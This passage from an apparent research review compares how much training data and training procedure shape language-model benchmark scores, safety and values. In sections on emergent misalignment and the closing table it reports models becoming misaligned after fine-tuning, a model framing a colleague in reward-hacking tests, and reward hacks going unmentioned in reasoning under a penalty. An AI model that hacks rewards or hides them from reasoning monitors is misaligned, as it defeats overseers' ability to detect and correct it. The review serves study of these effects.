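The overall average doesn't show how strongly the algorithm's effect on safety depended on the dataset. When trained on Chatbot Arena data, the PPO model scored 12.1 points higher on safety than the DPO model, but the two differed by less than a point on each of the other four datasets. Chatbot Arena collects votes from volunteers who compare chatbots, and Ivison and colleagues suggest that these volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. In this experiment, the algorithm mattered for safety only when the data made the model less safe. On truthfulness, PPO scored 8 points lower than DPO with Nectar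 data but 2.2 points higher with UltraFeedback data.

The amount of data can matter as much as its source. DPO scored 67.4 on truthfulness when trained on all 500,000 StackExchange pairs, compared with 56.2 when trained on the 60,908 pairs used in the table. Training on more pairs usually also means more updates, so part of this gap could be due to procedure.

Later work has examined the data side of this ranking more closely than the algorithm side. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts that each had five answers of graded quality. When they kept the worst answer as the rejected one and used UltraFeedback prompts, replacing low-quality preferred answers with the best ones raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5% and its TruthfulQA score from 56.1 to 62.2. When they instead kept the best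 answer as the preferred one and varied the rejected answer, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

They also compared SFT on the preferred answers with an online form of DPO, in which the current model writes the rejected answers. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three seeds.

| Data | SFT | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant 2 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 35.8 | 37.6 |

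The average data effect is about 18 points and the average procedure effect is about 1. But the UltraFeedback set had nine times as many prompts, so the data effect reflects both the quality and the quantity of the data. The procedure effect is small because, as Pan and colleagues prove, this form of DPO is almost the same as SFT with a KL penalty when β is small.

This is because pushing down a model's own samples has almost no effect on average. Suppose a model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. Pushing down a sampled "yes" lowers the score for "yes" by 0.3 units, and pushing down a sampled "no" raises it by 0.7. The average change is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7, which is zero. The model therefore learns almost entirely from the preferred answers. The result applies to one special form of DPO and doesn't show that SFT and preference optimization are generally interchangeable.

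In another experiment, Pan and colleagues varied the source of the samples by replacing 10% of the UltraFeedback data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model itself. This raised the win rate by 4.9 points when the preferred answers were good and by 1.9 when they were poor. The average procedure effect was 3.4 points, compared with 10.2 for the quality of the preferred answers. With good answers, the change also lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by 1.9 points.

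The main benchmark in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five preference datasets using DPO with fixed settings, so it does not compare data with algorithms. TruthfulQA scores ranged from 47.4 to 56.8 for a Llama model but only from 52.1 to 54.5 for a Qwen model, so the size of a data effect also depends on the starting model. In four of the datasets, 20% to 30% of the labels conflicted with an independent reward model's scores. Wrong labels might affect some algorithms more than others, but testing that would require more than one algorithm.

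The claim that preference data matter more than the choice between PPO and DPO has held up for benchmark scores, mainly because later studies keep finding large data effects. It may not hold for values. In *Value Drifts*, training on the same preference pairs raised one model's support for immigration by 0.53 under DPO but did not raise it under PPO.

### Pretraining text and training settings

A model's loss on ordinary text predicts its loss on test questions, but the relationship varies between models. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what changes it. For models trained in one way, the two losses lie close to a curve:

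test loss ≈ K · (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the models could reach, and K and κ are fitted to the checkpoints. Further training moves a model along its curve. The researchers looked for choices that put models on a different curve.

Changing the pretraining text affected losses on test questions much more than changing the architecture did. For example, two models of about 420 million parameters used Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. One was trained on educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu) and the other on general web text (C4). Their average losses on five collections of ordinary text were almost equal, at 3.63 and 3.61, but their average losses on test questions were 3.88 and 4.75. Transformers trained on the same texts had average losses of 4.04 and 4.78 on the test questions.

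Changing the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.003, the weight decay from 0.033 to 0.1, or the learning-rate schedule did not visibly shift the curve, but the range of settings was narrow. Runs with plain Adam generally failed to converge, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues excluded them. The remaining runs used AdamW, so the results don't cover SGD or Muon. Han and colleagues tested weight decays up to 1.0, where models with a higher pretraining loss did better after fine-tuning.

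*Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* partly fills the gap. It compared six optimizers, including Muon, on web text and also found that data mattered more. But both studies measure loss. A setting can leave a model on the same curve and still change how far along the curve the model gets, or how the model behaves when it writes its own answers.

### Insecure code and bad medical advice

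The clearest interaction in research on emergent misalignment comes from Schreiber and Goldstein, who fine-tuned 12 models on insecure code and, separately, on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned after training on medical advice, but only five did after training on code, even counting models that became misaligned with just one seed. Schreiber and Goldstein report significant misalignment in 28% of the code runs, though their appendix counts 7 of 23, which is 30%.

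Early stopping worked much less well on medical advice than on code, where it had preserved at least 90% of task skill in five of the seven misaligned runs. The medical models' last safe checkpoints came within the first four steps, when the models had made 4% to 72% of their progress, and one model had no safe checkpoint.

This contrast is less exact than it looks, because the code figures measure task skill and the medical figures measure training loss. The timing still suggests a real difference, since the last safe checkpoints came at steps 8 to 36 in the code runs but at steps 1 to 4 in the medical runs, which lasted at least 40 steps.

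The likely reason is that the medical data resemble the test. Many of the test prompts are about harm and human safety, so learning to give patients dangerous advice is close to learning to fail those prompts. Insecure code is further from those subjects. The results on truthfulness fit this explanation. Seven of the 12 medical models became less truthful, and for four of these, stopping training early, after at least 90% of the progress, avoided the problem. The same change of procedure on the same data can therefore protect one disposition and not another.

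Similar datasets can have similar effects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. A researcher who compared only these three datasets would find a data effect of at most 7.7 percentage points. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more easily to new subjects than to new kinds of task. For example, a model trained to be a harmful tutor in one subject is usually more harmful when tutoring other subjects than when writing summaries. Changing the subject of the training data is therefore a smaller change than switching from tutoring to summarizing.

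Some effects of data may persist across procedures. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give each harmless training example a risk score by comparing the weight change from one training step on it with the directions toward a deliberately harmful model and toward a safer one. They report that the scores transfer from LoRA to full fine-tuning, so an example that erodes safety under one method tends to do so under the other. The amount of training still matters. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on everyday instructions, its safety score first fell slowly, from about 5 to 4, while the weights moved quickly in the harmful direction. The score then dropped below 1, although the weights were moving more slowly.

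### How much the seed changes

To be distinguishable from chance, an effect of data or procedure has to be large compared with the differences between repeated runs of the same recipe. If those runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. About one pair in three would then differ by more than 4 points, even if only the seed changed. With five seeds per recipe, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to 1.9 points.

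The random seed tends to matter most on unfamiliar inputs, as in the stress tests by D'Amour and colleagues. Models trained with different seeds may therefore have similar benchmark scores but differ substantially in honesty or refusals.

Fraser and colleagues found a range of 73% to 82% across five seeds. This is an upper estimate of the seed's effect, because it was the most extreme case in their study and includes the randomness of generating answers. With 440 requests and a rate near 78%, that randomness alone could produce a typical range of up to about 4.6 points across five measurements. When they evaluated the same model repeatedly, the scores of fine-tuned models generally varied more than those of the original models.

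Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that the seed can change a study's conclusion. Insecure code caused significant misalignment in two of 12 models with one seed and in five of 11 with the other. On a 0-to-10 alignment scale, the gap between a model's insecure-code and secure-code versions changed by an average of 0.6 points between seeds. Reducing GPT-4o's learning rate narrowed its gap by 1.8 points, about three times as much, so that effect is probably not due to the seed alone.

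A result that is significant with only one seed doesn't necessarily mean that the seeds behaved differently. For Llama-3.1-70B, the two seeds gave gaps of 0.99 and 2.06 points in the same direction, and the smaller gap just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051). Sometimes the difference between seeds is too large to dismiss this way. In the reward-hacking experiments by Golechha and colleagues, Olmo 7B framed a colleague in 65% of tests with one seed and 39% with the other.

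Using too few test questions also adds noise. When Zhang and colleagues compared learning-rate schedules, the largest alignment advantage at a lower loss fell from 14.4 points with 24 questions about harmful behavior to 9.1 with 50, 4.1 with 100 and 1.5 with 320.

Accidental differences between datasets can also look like effects of procedure. Answer length had a large effect in the experiment by Rao and colleagues, so a researcher who compared two algorithms using datasets with different answer lengths could easily mistake the effect of length for an effect of the algorithm.

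### The main effects side by side

Each row of this table uses its own measure, so the sizes of data and procedure effects can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Held fixed | Changed | Procedure effect | Data effect in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortesi and colleagues | Starting weights, stock data | Optimizer | Predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as repeated runs, in 11 of 12 comparisons | Not measured |
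| Qu and colleagues | Llama 2-7B, mathematics data | Muon instead of Adam, all weights | Average on older benchmarks 55.4% instead of 56.8% | Not measured |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Architecture, pretraining text | Learning rate, schedule, weight decay | No visible shift in the loss curve | Large shift with different text |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly data | Tuned training settings | Unsafe responses 4.62% instead of 15.96% | No unsafe responses with 15,000 Orca examples |
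| Schreiber and Goldstein | GPT-4o, code data | Lower learning rate | Gap between insecure-code and secure-code versions 0.56 instead of 2.38 | The gap is itself a data effect |
| Kaczér and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful data | KL penalty | Misaligned answers 1.6% instead of 18.8% | 1.0% after adding 5% selected harmless data |
| Chu and colleagues | Checkpoint, training rule | RL instead of more SFT | 15.0% instead of 3.4% of text card hands solved under new rules | SFT on examples with mistakes also did worse under new rules |
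| Joshi and colleagues | Llama 8B, knowledge data | Gentler SFT settings | Other tasks up 0.55 points instead of down 33.00 | Not measured |
| Ivison and colleagues | Starting model, preference pairs | PPO instead of DPO | Overall score 0.7 points higher | About 2.8 points between two datasets |
| Pan and colleagues | Starting model, UltraFeedback prompts | 10% of pairs with the model's own rejected answers | Win rate up 4.9 points with good preferred answers, 1.9 with poor ones | 8.7 points without these pairs, 11.7 with them |
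| Bhatia and colleagues | Llama-3-3B, preference pairs | PPO, DPO or SimPO | Support for immigration up 0.00, 0.53 or 0.15 | With labels reversed, opposition up 0.08, 0.46 or 0.02 |
| Askin and colleagues | Teachers, general prompts | SFT, on-policy or off-policy distillation | Misaligned answers 57.6%, 67.2% or 71.5% | 25.6%, 24.5% or 31.8% with mathematics problems |
| Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* | Training tasks | Penalty applied to written reasoning | Unmentioned reward hacks up from 11.2% to 36.4% during training | Not measured |

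The data effect is clearly larger in the rows for Mayilvahanan, Ivison, Pan and Askin and their colleagues. The two effects are closer in the studies by Kim and by Kaczér and their colleagues, both of which looked for procedures that prevent a known harm. A procedure chosen to prevent a harm will usually have a larger effect than an ordinary choice between two algorithms. The KL penalty also prevented much of the intended learning, while the selected harmless data did not.

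In the study by Bhatia and colleagues, the labels on the preference pairs determined which stance the model moved toward, and the algorithm strongly affected how far it moved. Reversing the labels made a large difference under DPO and very little under PPO. Because the size of the data effect depended on the procedure, a single ranking of the two effects would be misleading.
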